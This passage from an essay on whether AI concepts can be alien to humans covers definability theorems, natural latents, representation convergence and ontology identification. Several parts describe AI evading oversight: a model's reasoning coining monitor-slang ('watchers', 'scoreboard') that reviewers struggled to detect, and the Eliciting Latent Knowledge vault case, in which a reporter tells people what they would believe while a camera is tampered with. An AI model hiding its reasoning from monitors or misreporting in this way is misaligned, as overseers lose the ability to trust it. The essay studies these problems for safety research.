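The arguments so far concern aliens and gods as much as machines. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) focus on AI. The *content* of a word or an internal state is what it represents, and *metasemantics* studies what makes it represent that and not something else. Cappelen and Dever hold that whatever gives an AI system's states their content will be at least somewhat alien to us, and they discuss how people might communicate with a system whose contents were alien too.

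An AI's word could get its meaning in a different way from a human's word, or it could mean something humans have no concept for. "Water" means water in English partly because English speakers have drunk it and washed in it. A language model learned the word from text, but could still mean water by it. Suppose a hospital program trains on patients' records and labels some of them "high risk". The label might be about the risk of death, as the doctors intended, or about a pattern in the records that matches no human category but helped the program score well in training. In the second case, the label would have an alien meaning even though it is ordinary English.

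*Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics*, the abstract of a talk on the same subject, calls much of the work exploratory and says a large part of its aim is to convince readers that the possibility is real. The philosopher Matti Eklund, who responds to Cappelen and Dever, separates this possibility from the better-known dispute about whether AI systems understand language at all. Someone who thinks they do must still ask whether the systems mean the same things people mean.

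An AI seems more likely to form alien concepts in some subjects than in others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* expects even very advanced systems to keep roughly human concepts of things like dogs and chairs, because there may be no better way to identify what people call a dog than by the features people use. It expects much more divergence in physics and mathematics. People have replaced most of the ancient Greeks' concepts of fundamental physics, but not their concept of a dog. The essay also mentions that a language model might, by learning a human language, acquire its *ontology*, the things and properties its speakers use to describe the world. That would give the model a link to human thought that a visitor from Saturn would not have.

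### A mind that began with our concepts

This link suggests an argument that people could learn any concept a language model forms.

1. A language model's first concepts come from human writing, so people already have them.
2. The model forms each later concept from concepts that it has at the time.
3. If people have the concepts from which the model formed a new one, they can learn the new one.
4. So people can learn the model's first new concept, then the next, and so on up to the latest.

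The result would be a *chain of definitions*, a series of steps that leads from old concepts to a new one, with each step stated in terms already understood. The argument is strongest for formal mathematics. Lean requires a definition for every new term, so each term in a Lean proof can be traced back to a small set of basic notions, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

Outside formal mathematics, each premise is less certain. A language model never goes through a stage where it has only human concepts. Its weights start out random, and as it learns to predict text it can acquire groupings that nobody has described along with the ones that have names. It also doesn't form new concepts only by defining them. Each change to the weights starts from the current weights, but this causal connection doesn't mean that anyone could define the new concept in terms of the old ones.

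The third premise holds only if each step is exact. If people understood 99 per cent of each new concept and the losses compounded, they would understand only about 37 per cent of the hundredth. Small losses like these could make Plutonian untranslatable into English even though each neighbouring pair of languages was close.

The history of French shows both the strength and the weakness of the argument. French developed from Latin over some two thousand years, and in every generation parents and children understood each other. Yet a Parisian today cannot read Cicero without studying Latin, so the unbroken chain did not keep the two languages mutually intelligible. The Parisian can learn Latin without working back through sixty or more generations of speakers, because the Romans were also human, with similar senses, needs and abilities to learn. A model shares much of our writing, but it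 shares our senses, needs and abilities to learn only in part.

### Lost steps, long chains and patterns without sentences

Developers could save a copy of a model at every training step, which would partly answer the objection that training leaves no record of the steps. Normally the program overwrites the old weights with new ones, and nobody writes down which concepts changed. A copy of a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 gigabytes, so doing this for a 10,400-step run like DeepSeek's would take about 146 terabytes, which a company can easily store. But each copy is a list of numbers, so researchers would still have to find out what the model represented at each stage, and one concept may have developed gradually over thousands of steps.

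The missing record matters less than it seems to, because a learner can reach a concept without retracing the discoverer's route. Physics students learn about force without repeating Newton's years of work, and Kuhn's students reach the same concept through different examples. To teach a machine concept, people need some route to it. Without the record, the model's history does not provide one, but people could construct one afterwards.

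A second objection is that the chain may be too long. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, and someone who read one every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 24 years to finish. Most of those lines are proof steps, not definitions, and a good teacher would leave out nearly all of them. But if a concept did need a chain that long and nobody found a shortcut, nearly everyone would lack the time to learn it, however easy each step was.

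Nobody learns all the sciences, but people specialise, so someone learns each scientific concept. Kuhn observed that each scientific field has its own vocabulary and that no common language can express everything in all of them, or even in any two. Specialists could divide up machine concepts in the same way, as long as there are enough people to learn them. If models form new concepts faster than all the specialists together can learn them, the number of unlearned concepts will grow, even if every one of them is learnable. For current models, this seems a more likely barrier than anything in Nagel's or McGinn's arguments.

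The third and most fundamental objection is that some steps may rest on patterns no sentence captures. A network can base a distinction on thousands of small, unnamed differences, combined in a way nobody could write down in a usable form. Such a distinction has no definition to put in the chain.

Many human concepts have no usable definition. People recognise a friend's face or the taste of cinnamon without being able to define them, and in Kuhn's account, students learn "force" mostly from examples. So people can learn a concept even if no sentence defines it. But examples teach a concept only to someone who can notice what they have in common. If a network sorts patients by 10,000 measurements that each differ only slightly between groups, a doctor could study thousands of cases and see no pattern.

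An instrument might help. Nobody can feel radioactivity at ordinary levels, but physicists detected it with photographic plates and electrical instruments, then worked out its causes and effects. Doctors could use the network in the same way and name its grouping. At first the name would mean little more than "whatever the network picks out", so the doctors could refer to the group without understanding what unites it. They would begin to have the concept once they could say what else is true of such patients and predict how a new one will respond to a treatment the network was never asked about.

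## The conditions under which a new concept can be put in human terms

To replace the network's label with a description of their own, the doctors need a vocabulary rich enough to define the label and a definition short enough to use. If they lack either, they may still learn the concept from examples, but only if they can observe enough of the network's input.

### What the old terms can define

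An *explicit definition* states, in old terms, exactly what a new term applies to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians traditionally require two things of such a definition. It must let anyone rewrite any sentence containing the new term as an equivalent sentence without it, and it must not let anyone prove a claim in the old terms that they couldn't prove before. "A number is *middling* if it is greater than 3 and less than 10" meets both requirements. "*Vulcan* is the planet inside Mercury's orbit" fails the second, because astronomers could use it to prove that there is a planet inside Mercury's orbit.

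In 1900 the Italian logician Alessandro Padoa published a method for showing that old terms cannot define a new one. The method requires only two possible situations that fit the theory and match on all the old terms but differ on the new one. A definition in the old terms would give the same result in both situations, so no such definition can exist.

For example, a language might have "parent" as its only old term, and a theory might add the new term "mother". Ann has two parents, Pat and Sam, and under the theory exactly one of them is her mother. Her mother could be either Pat or Sam without any change in who is whose parent, so "parent" alone cannot define "mother". If the language also has the word "female", and under the theory mothers are female and Ann's other parent is not, then the two possibilities differ in who is female, and "mother" can be defined as "female parent".

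A hospital could run the same test on its network. If the doctors' terms describe two patients identically, but the network labels only one of them "high risk", no definition in those terms can match the label.

The Dutch logician Evert Beth proved the converse in 1953. If the theory leaves only one way to apply the new term in every situation that the old terms allow, then an explicit definition exists, even if nobody has noticed it. Suppose someone introduces a property G of whole numbers with three rules:

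1. G applies to 0 if and only if it applies to 0 or to 1.
2. G applies to 1 if and only if it applies to neither 0 nor 1.
3. G applies to no other number.

The rules allow only one possibility for G, even though they look circular. If G applied to 1, the second rule would imply that it did not, so G does not apply to 1. G must then apply to 0, because if it applied to neither number, the second rule would make it apply to 1. This also satisfies the first rule, so the explicit definition of G is "*x* = 0".

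Beth's theorem holds for first-order languages, in which "all" and "some" refer to individual things but not to properties of things. It fails for richer languages that can generalise about properties. The theorem also requires the old terms to determine whether the new one applies in every possible situation, so a hospital cannot conclude that a definition exists just because it has never seen two such patients.

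People regularly learn concepts that fail this condition. Logicians can give every sentence of arithmetic a code number, and Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the codes of the true sentences. Logicians still understand "true sentence of arithmetic" because they can define it in a richer language. Students also learn the theoretical terms of physics, even though philosophers tried for decades to define those terms through observations, with little success.

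For a neural network, by contrast, the condition is very easy to meet. A network computes its output from its inputs through a finite series of arithmetical operations. Writing out all the operations gives an explicit definition of the label, as long as the old terms include arithmetic and every measurement the network receives. But for a network with 7 billion weights, reading the weights aloud at one per second would take about 220 years.

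### When the definition is too long

Chunking, or naming combinations of old terms, can shorten descriptions so much that a concept is easy to use but nearly impossible to spell out in the original terms. If a *double step* is two steps, a *quadruple step* is two double steps, and so on, then after 20 such definitions one term stands for 1,048,576 steps.

New assumptions can save even more. In 1936 Kurt Gödel showed that some theorems have short proofs in a strong system of axioms but only enormously long ones in a weaker system. For any function *f* that a computer could calculate, however fast it grows, there is a statement with proofs in both systems for which

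*length of shortest proof in the weaker system > f(length of shortest proof in the stronger system)*

An example is the statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than a googolplex of symbols". Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is 10^(10^100). If the statement had such a short proof, Peano arithmetic could also prove that this proof exists, and so would contradict itself. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement is true. Peano arithmetic can prove the statement, but only with a proof at least a googolplex symbols long, such as one that checks that every shorter string is not a proof. If we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the argument above becomes a short proof.

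This example is artificial, but Harvey Friedman found more natural ones. One concerns sequences of branching diagrams in which some diagram must eventually fit inside a later one. In Peano arithmetic, the number of symbols in the shortest proof of a particular case is at least the value of a tower of a thousand 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on), but the proof is short in a stronger system.

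So a machine that reasons from a strong assumption could have a short proof of something that people without the assumption could never prove in practice. More reading time would not help them, but adopting the assumption would, if they had good reason to believe it. Gödel's theorem doesn't show that any of the 2026 proofs are like this. The length of a proof's first version, such as the Riemann proof's, is a poor guide to the length of the shortest one.

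### Growing a concept from a seed

People rarely teach everyday concepts by defining them fully. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that someone can teach another person what an avocado is with a few examples, without listing every avocado. Hu explains this using *description length*. The description length K(*x*) of data *x* is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs *x*.

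Hu treats a concept as one part of a thinker's experience, such as everything to do with horses. The whole must follow from the two parts together, and each part must follow from the whole and the other part. The quality of the split depends on how much it duplicates:

*excess = K(part 1) + K(part 2) − K(whole)*

Suppose a collection of photographs takes 2,000 bits to describe, 1,000 for the horses and 1,000 for the cows, ignoring anything the animals have in common. Sorting the photographs by animal gives an excess of zero. Cutting every photograph down the middle is a worse split, because both halves show the same coat colour and light. If 400 bits appear in both halves, each half takes 1,200 bits, so the total is 2,400 and the excess is 400.

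To pass on a concept, the sender gives the receiver a small *seed* for each part. In a video of a cat, the sender might outline the cat in the first frame, and the receiver then follows it through the rest. Formally, the receiver chooses the split for which the parts are cheapest to describe given their seeds. Leaving out small corrections, Hu proves that

*K(seed 1) + K(seed 2) ≥ excess*

This follows because describing a part never takes more bits than describing its seed and then whatever the seed leaves out. The total left out is at most K(whole), since the receiver could always put everything in one part and nothing in the other. Small seeds can therefore pick out only splits with little excess. To get the receiver to cut the photographs down the middle, the sender would need seeds of at least 400 bits.

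But the sender could say "the left half of each photograph", which takes far fewer than 400 bits. Hu's limit applies to a receiver who grows a concept from a seed, not to one who follows an instruction. An unnatural grouping may therefore be easy to define but hard to teach by example, while a natural one may be hard to define but easy to teach by example.

A small excess doesn't make a concept easy to teach either. Hu shows that a body of experience has only a limited number of splits with an excess of up to *L* bits, so a sender could identify one with a label of about *L* bits, plus a small amount that grows with the logarithm of the total description length. But the receiver would have to search for the splits, and no program can compute description lengths exactly, so real learners have to approximate them. Both sides also need similar experience. An English speaker can teach a Chinese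 speaker the word "horse" by translating it, but someone who has never encountered a horse needs a long description.

### Concepts that any observer can recover

*Natural latents* are hidden quantities that observers can share even if their minds work quite differently. A *latent* is something that an observer doesn't see directly but uses to explain what they do see, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent natural if it meets two conditions:

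1. *Mediation.* For someone who knows the latent's value, learning about one part of the system does not help to predict another part.
2. *Redundancy.* Each part on its own is enough to work out the latent's value.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and Alice and Bob do not know this. Alice sees 500 flips and Bob sees 500 different ones. Each uses the share of heads as an estimate of the bias, and the typical error is

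*√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.02*

Alice and Bob have seen no flips in common, but their estimates of the coin's bias nearly agree, so the bias approximately meets the redundancy condition. It meets the mediation condition exactly, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one flip from another. They therefore share the concept of the coin's bias, whatever each calls it.

Now consider the parity of all 1,000 flips, that is, whether the total number of heads is even or odd. Alice can count the heads in her own half, but she also needs to know whether Bob's number is even. The probability that it is even is

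*½ + ½ × (1 − 2 × 0.7)^500*

which differs from one half by less than 10⁻¹⁹⁹. Alice can only guess, and so can Bob. If someone labelled sets of 1,000 flips "good" or "bad" according to their parity, Alice could look at her halves and the labels forever without finding the rule.

Anyone who can count can still understand parity, because its definition is one sentence long. Alice doesn't know the parity and can't discover the rule from her half, but she can understand the concept. A concept can therefore be expressible without being a natural latent, though people may need a definition or more of the data to understand it.

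Heat and temperature differ in a similar way. A cupful of water from a well-mixed bath is enough to tell you the temperature of the whole bath, but not to tell you how much ice the bath could melt. Temperature in a gas is one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples. Once a gas has settled down, any sizeable region has nearly the same temperature, and distant regions are otherwise roughly independent.

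### When one observer's latent is a function of another's

In Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem, two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world. Each has a latent that meets the mediation condition, so it accounts for the whole connection between the parts, but the two latents may otherwise be completely different. Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers also meets the redundancy condition.

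Redundancy is enough because Alice can calculate her latent from either part and always get the same result. The two parts are independent once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, and independent results can only match every time if neither varies. So for each value of Bob's latent, Alice's has just one value.

Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use a complete record of the first part as his latent. This trivially meets the mediation condition, since the first part cannot vary with the second once it is fixed. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of the first part alone. Bob could equally have used the second part, so Alice's latent must also be a function of the second part alone.

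The theorem also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem implies that someone who knows the exact bias but has seen no flips has at most twice the 0.058 bits of uncertainty, or about 0.12 bits.

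The assumptions are harder to meet when one observer has discovered something new. A machine that has made a discovery predicts things that people do not, so their predictions don't agree until people have tested and accepted the machine's. People's concepts must also account for the connection between the two parts. If doctors cannot explain why a raised pulse at night goes with later surgery, their concepts do not meet the mediation condition. The theorem therefore better supports the idea that a machine's concepts will determine our old ones than the idea that ours will determine the machine's new ones.

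If a new concept is redundant, so that every large enough part of the data reveals it, people have many places to look for it. But they still have to find the function that extracts it, and the theorem puts no limit on how complicated that function is.

### Would an AI use the same concepts?

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that different minds learning about the same world will mostly arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth thinks it is probably true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, wrote in 2022 that an AI does not build its thoughts from human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth calls this the main source of their disagreement and gives Yudkowsky perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being right. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth would consider a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe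 reasonable, because nothing inside the machine would reliably correspond to human instructions.

Yudkowsky's reply to the post is more moderate. He would not be surprised if an AI had a distinct concept of electrons, because electrons help to predict the natural world. He expects an AI's concepts to differ more from ours when they concern action, and most when they depend on how the thinker itself works. For example, an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand" and instead classify problems by how well seven kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky thinks that human values and *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, both depend heavily on how humans work.

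Yudkowsky also guesses that more of the disagreement is about whether training can reliably point an AI at a concept that it has. Wentworth doubts that they disagree on this, because he doesn't expect today's kind of training to do that reliably either. Their main dispute is therefore about the concepts themselves.

The redundancy condition gives some support to Yudkowsky's ranking, because evidence of electrons is everywhere, while evidence of what people find easy to understand exists only where there are people. But a language model has plenty of that evidence too. Textbooks put easy topics first and students complain about hard ones, so any large enough collection of human writing shows which topics people find easy. Another commenter argues similarly that an AI that predicts people well will probably represent their values, because people act on them.

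But a system can contain the information for a concept without using the concept. Wentworth illustrates this with an AI that models the whole world directly in terms of quantum fields. It could pass a physics exam by simulating the examiner and finding the answers the examiner would mark correct, without using a human concept. Wentworth doesn't expect real AI systems to work this way, but the example shows that an AI's success at a task doesn't guarantee that it shares our concepts. Temperature would still be a function of the quantum fields in such a system, but the function might be far too long for anyone to use.

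Wentworth and Lorell's best answer relies on real systems having limited capacity. A natural latent contains the least information that still accounts for the whole connection between the parts, so a system that has to predict one part from another, and can't keep every detail, will tend to represent something like that latent. This argument is good for concepts like temperature but weaker for concepts with only approximate natural latents, because different systems could reasonably settle on different approximations.

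### Do separately trained networks converge?

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, separately trained networks should come to represent the world in similar ways. In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow, even if some learn from text and others from images.

Their best-known test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with captions. For each image, they found the 10 other images that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the caption with a language model, and compared the two lists:

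*agreement = number of items on both lists ÷ 10*

Stronger language models agreed more with the vision model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more images. With 1,024 pairs, the average agreement was 0.135, or between one and two items out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. With 15 million pairs, it fell to 0.008. That is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million at that size, but the models agree very little about which items are most alike.

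Vision and language models agree less in larger collections because in a small one, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues compared lists containing the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, agreement stayed stable at every size. So the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the members differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail doesn't fully explain the difference.

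Models that learn from the same kind of data are much more alike. In the same large collections, pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still shared about 35 to 62 per cent of the nearest items. Six language models also ordered the similarities within a category nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) provides the most impressive evidence of agreement between text models. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a network uses to represent a text. The paper introduces vec2vec, a program that translates one network's embeddings into another's without being told which embeddings belong to the same text. For one pair of networks, it picked out the right text among about 8,000 candidates 99 per cent of the time. This was a favourable case, because the test texts came from the same collection as the training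 texts. Still, the two networks must arrange texts very similarly for the program to match their embeddings by arrangement alone.

Measures of similarity can also mislead. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some scores rise with network size even if the networks have nothing in common. Larger networks use longer lists of numbers, which raises the score by chance, and they have more layers, so researchers can pick the best match from more pairs of layers. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs of images and captions many times to measure how high the score went by chance. After the correction, the apparent convergence in overall layout largely disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighbourhoods covered about 1 per cent of a small collection, so the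 remaining agreement is also about broad categories.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights scored 0.864 with one another on a common measure of similarity, while trained ones scored only 0.612. The paper concludes that training makes models less alike, and that the remaining similarity comes from their shared design and data. The first conclusion may be too strong, since this is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable without correction. But the result shows that a high score need not reflect anything the models have learned.

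Even a reliable score would not establish what the networks represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. If a network's internal state becomes active for wolves and also for snow, it might represent wolves and sometimes misrepresent snow as a wolf, or it might represent *wolf or snow* and always be correct. Two networks that learned to detect the snow in wolf pictures would match closely without either having the concept of a wolf.

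Overall, the evidence supports the natural abstraction hypothesis for broad categories and for networks that learn from similar text. This doesn't establish the hypothesis, because such networks could agree just because they learned the same human classifications, even if others would describe the world equally well. Networks may also agree with one another much more than with people, as they did in the word-association experiment. If this holds for new concepts too, an AI system may learn a concept from another AI system more easily than people can.

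### What a human starting point contributes

A model that starts from human language may still form concepts that human language can't define, as the objections to the argument from shared origin showed. But it already has the vocabulary people would want a definition to use. If that vocabulary can define a new concept, the model can at least try out definitions and check them against its own classifications. An AI that had learned only from sensors would first have to learn the words.

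The starting point also shortens explanations. What people need to learn is the description length of the new concept given what they already know:

*K(new concept | what people already know)*

If a new concept differs from a familiar one in only one way, a sentence may be enough to explain it. A model trained on a great deal of human writing can also estimate fairly well what its audience knows and choose examples to suit. This doesn't help much when the difference takes a very long description, as with a grouping that depends on small differences in 10,000 measurements.

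How much examples help people learn a concept depends on where the concept came from. People and language models have overlapping evidence about everyday life, because people wrote the text and live in the world it describes. The overlap is smaller when a model learns from raw measurements, or from millions of attempted proofs that nobody reads. People can then see the model's evidence only if someone keeps it. If the hospital stores the labels but deletes the measurements behind them, the doctors may, like Alice with the parity labels, look for a rule in the wrong half of the data.

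## When an old word acquires a new meaning

A learner can revise a concept and keep the old word for it. People may then understand its reports in the old sense without noticing the change, whereas doctors who cannot find the rule behind a network's label at least know that they are missing something.

This happens between people too. The English chemist John Dalton, who founded modern atomic theory in the early nineteenth century, held that all atoms of an element weigh the same. Chemists now know that about three quarters of chlorine atoms have a mass of 35 units and the rest 37. Suppose a modern chemist told Dalton that a flask held only chlorine atoms. Dalton would understand every word and believe the true sentence, but he would wrongly conclude that all the atoms had the same mass. Asking whether their masses differed would expose the misunderstanding, but Dalton considered equal weight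 part of what made them atoms of one element, so he would have no reason to ask unless the chemist used an unfamiliar word like "isotope".

In March 2026 OpenAI reported a modest case in one of its models. During reinforcement learning, the model's written reasoning increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to mean whatever might be monitoring or scoring it, rather than anything in the task. Researchers found these ordinary words only through extensive manual review, while odder words were easier to spot. The change is more like slang than a revised concept, since English can easily express "whatever scores me", but anyone who took "scoreboard" literally would still have misread the reasoning.

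### What stays fixed when a theory changes

A word's *reference* is what it picks out in the world. Putnam (1975), in *What Is "Realism"?*, argues that a word can keep its reference while the theory around it changes. For example, nothing exactly fits the description of electrons in Niels Bohr's early theory, so if "electron" meant "whatever exactly fits that description", Bohr was talking about nothing. Putnam instead takes him to have been talking about the particles that have the right charge and mass and whose flow is the electric current in a wire. Bohr kept the word when he helped to develop quantum mechanics.

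Putnam's rule is the *principle of the benefit of the doubt*. If a speaker's description fits nothing because of a factual mistake, we should assume the speaker would accept a reasonable correction. Dalton's "atom" and Mendel's "gene" keep their reference under this rule, but "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, does not.

Shared reference helps when a model has improved its theory of something people can already identify. If someone asks how many atoms a grain of salt contains, the answer will be about the things they meant. But shared reference doesn't prevent all misunderstanding. Dalton and the modern chemist are talking about the same atoms, and Dalton still draws a false conclusion.

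The principle also applies only where it is clear how to correct the description. The Florentines' "degree of heat" could be corrected to either "heat" or "temperature", and the principle gives no way to choose between them. *Theoretical terms and the Principle of the Benefit of Doubt* argues that the principle has no justification at all. One reason Putnam gives for it is that otherwise we might have to conclude that no scientific term, including our own, refers to anything. Wanting to avoid a conclusion is a weak reason to reject it. People could still use the principle to make a first guess about what a machine means, and then test the guess.

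Putnam also held that "water" already referred to H₂O in 1750, because people used it for whatever was the same substance as the liquid in their rivers. McDowell, in *Externalism without Essentialism*, replies that this requires a single notion of "same substance", which Putnam could no longer rely on once he accepted that natural kinds depend on people's interests. In heavy water, for example, each hydrogen atom has an extra neutron. Heavy water consists of hydrogen and oxygen in the usual proportions and would put out a fire, but it freezes at nearly 4 °C, and mice that drink nothing else die, so whether it is the same substance as river water depends on one's purpose in asking.

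### A goal stated in atoms

The same difficulty arises when an AI system with a goal changes how it describes the world. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website that Yudkowsky founded, describes a hypothetical system built to make as much diamond as possible. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The programmers know about atoms but not what they are made of. In the system's model of the world, each atom is an entry with a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. To measure diamond, the system counts the type-6 entries whose lists contain exactly four others of type 6.

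Then the system discovers nuclear physics. Its best models of the world now contain protons, neutrons and electrons but no type-6 entries, so it counts no diamond in any future they predict. It chooses the plan with the most expected diamond:

*expected diamond = sum over models of (probability of the model × amount of diamond it predicts)*

Suppose nuclear models have a total probability of 99.9999 per cent. They add nothing to the sum under any plan, so the models that share the remaining one in a million determine which plan the system chooses. Arbital gives the example of a universe of old-style atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the system's camera. The system would try to make diamond in the universe outside that computer, and it is hard to predict what it would do in ours.

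Common sense suggests that a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons. Arbital calls this kind of correction *utility rebinding* and treats finding a general formula for it as an open problem.

Even the sensible correction leaves open whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds, so it can make diamond, but half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The programmers did not know about neutrons, so their original goal doesn't cover this case. Someone who wants diamond for drill bits may not care, but someone who wants it to last forever will. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Chimpanzees have some of the mental abilities we value in people and lack others, so whether we call them people depends on what we care about. A system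 that redefines an old word may therefore settle a question of values without anyone noticing.

A commenter on the article objects that the problem comes from the artificial example, in which programmers write the goal directly into one model of the world. A system that learned a word's meaning from experience could use the same ability to work out what the word means in the new physics. This is a good answer to the disappearing type-6 entries, and it suits language models, whose training text describes diamonds both as gems and as arrangements of nuclei and electrons. But it doesn't settle cases like carbon-14 if the people who used the word had never considered them.

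### Translating a goal

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) divides the problem into changes of granularity and changes of context. A change of granularity means describing the same surroundings in more or less detail, such as in terms of nuclei instead of atoms. In a change of context, the level of detail stays the same but the circumstances differ. For example, pointing a finger is neutral in one culture and insulting in another.

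For changes of granularity, de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to translate a goal automatically. It uses a map that gives, for each state in the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state in the old one. The goal then carries over:

*value of a new state = sum over old states of (probability of corresponding to the old state × value of the old state)*

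A program looks for two maps, one from the new model to the old and one back, that let each model simulate the other. To test them, it translates a state of the new model into the old one, works out what an action would do there, and translates the result back. The closer the result is to the new model's own prediction, the better the maps. The program makes the same comparison in the other direction and also checks that the models predict similar sensor readings. It then gradually adjusts the maps to reduce the total mismatch.

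De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, the new ends corresponded to the old ends, the new second position to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle position corresponded about equally to the old second and third. The agent valued only the right end, so it would still go there.

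The result is less clear if the goal was to stand in the third of the four positions. The same map gives the new fourth position a value of 1 and the middle one about 0.5, so the agent goes to the fourth. That is correct if the point was to be one step from the right end, but wrong if it was to be two steps from the left end.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. It also matches states by how well they predict, without considering what people want from them. Carbon-14 behaves almost exactly like other carbon in chemical reactions, so this method would probably count it as carbon.

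A goal defined by sensor readings would need no translation, because the readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this option because readings only stand in for what people care about, and a system may learn to manipulate them.

### The guarded vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how people could find out what a system represents beyond its sensor readings. They imagine an AI system that runs a vault containing a diamond. One part, the *predictor*, forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries out a plan, and people judge the plan by the forecast. Some plans look good only because they end with a fake diamond on display or a camera showing a false picture. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some way. Developers therefore train another part, the *reporter*, to answer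 questions using the predictor's internal activity.

People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would get all of these right. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor represents. A *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | Is the diamond in the vault? Direct translator | Is the diamond in the vault? Human simulator |
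|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | No |
| A thief takes it and makes the camera show an old picture | No | Yes |

If people label a case of the third kind by watching the video, they will label it wrongly, and the wrong label will reward the human simulator. For that reporter, "in the vault" effectively means "in the vault as far as anyone can tell", but it still gives the same answers on every easy case.

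A direct translator also has to handle differences in ontology. The predictor may record only what occupies each point in space, so the reporter would have to search through the points to find the diamond. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, in which a predictor's internal steps do not correspond to any concept people would recognise.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers several remedies and describes how each might fail. Developers could favour the simpler reporter, but translating from a very large predictor may be more complicated than simulating a person. One person could run the vault, try to fool the others and then provide the true labels, but a reporter could match those labels by simulating the best possible reasoner who has only human concepts. AI assistants could first teach people more science, but a network might learn things far more easily than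 an assistant could explain them. People could adopt the predictor's way of describing the world, but if that description has no concept of a diamond, it is unclear how they would use it to tell whether the diamond is still in the vault.

Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to clear cases, in which the diamond is definitely gone and the system has the information needed to report it. They set aside borderline cases like carbon-14.

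### Whether easy cases settle hard ones

One argument holds that no automatic method could safely extend people's concepts from easy cases to hard ones.

1. Suppose a method can start from any set of correctly labelled cases and find a reporter that never wrongly answers yes, and that correctly answers yes to at least one new case.
2. Developers can add the new case to the labelled set and run the method again.
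3. They can repeat this until the method has dealt with every case.
4. So a finite set of easy labels would settle how the concept applies even in the strangest cases.
5. But how to extend a concept to strange cases depends on what people value, and the easy labels say nothing about that.
6. So no such method exists.

Suppose a machine rebuilds a dog with every molecule replaced by its mirror image. The dog seems healthy but will starve because it can't live on ordinary food. The same change to a diamond would make no difference to anyone. People who have never heard of mirror-image molecules can't label such cases in advance, but a reporter would still have to treat "Is the dog healthy?" differently from "Is the diamond in the vault?"

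The third step needs more support. If there are infinitely many cases, adding one at a time may never reach the ones that matter. A program that sorts essays by topic could keep adding essays forever that differ from earlier ones only in the number of blank spaces at the end. Real methods also make mistakes. A method that is right 99.9 per cent of the time would almost certainly add at least one false label in 5,000 rounds, and later rounds would build on that error.

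A more basic objection is that repetition creates no information. If the process got every case right, the first labels and the method's own assumptions must already have determined the answers. The labels alone are never enough, because any set of labelled cat and dog pictures fits countless rules. Networks still learn to tell cats from dogs because they favour some rules over others. So the objection shows that a method needs suitable assumptions of its own, not that no method can work. Such assumptions may be easier to supply for concepts that are natural latents.

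Alternatively, a reporter could answer "unclear" in strange cases, and people could choose only plans that leave the diamond clearly safe. This is probably the most practical reply. But the reporter would still have to recognise which cases are strange, and the mirror-image dog looks normal.

### Honesty and perfect feedback

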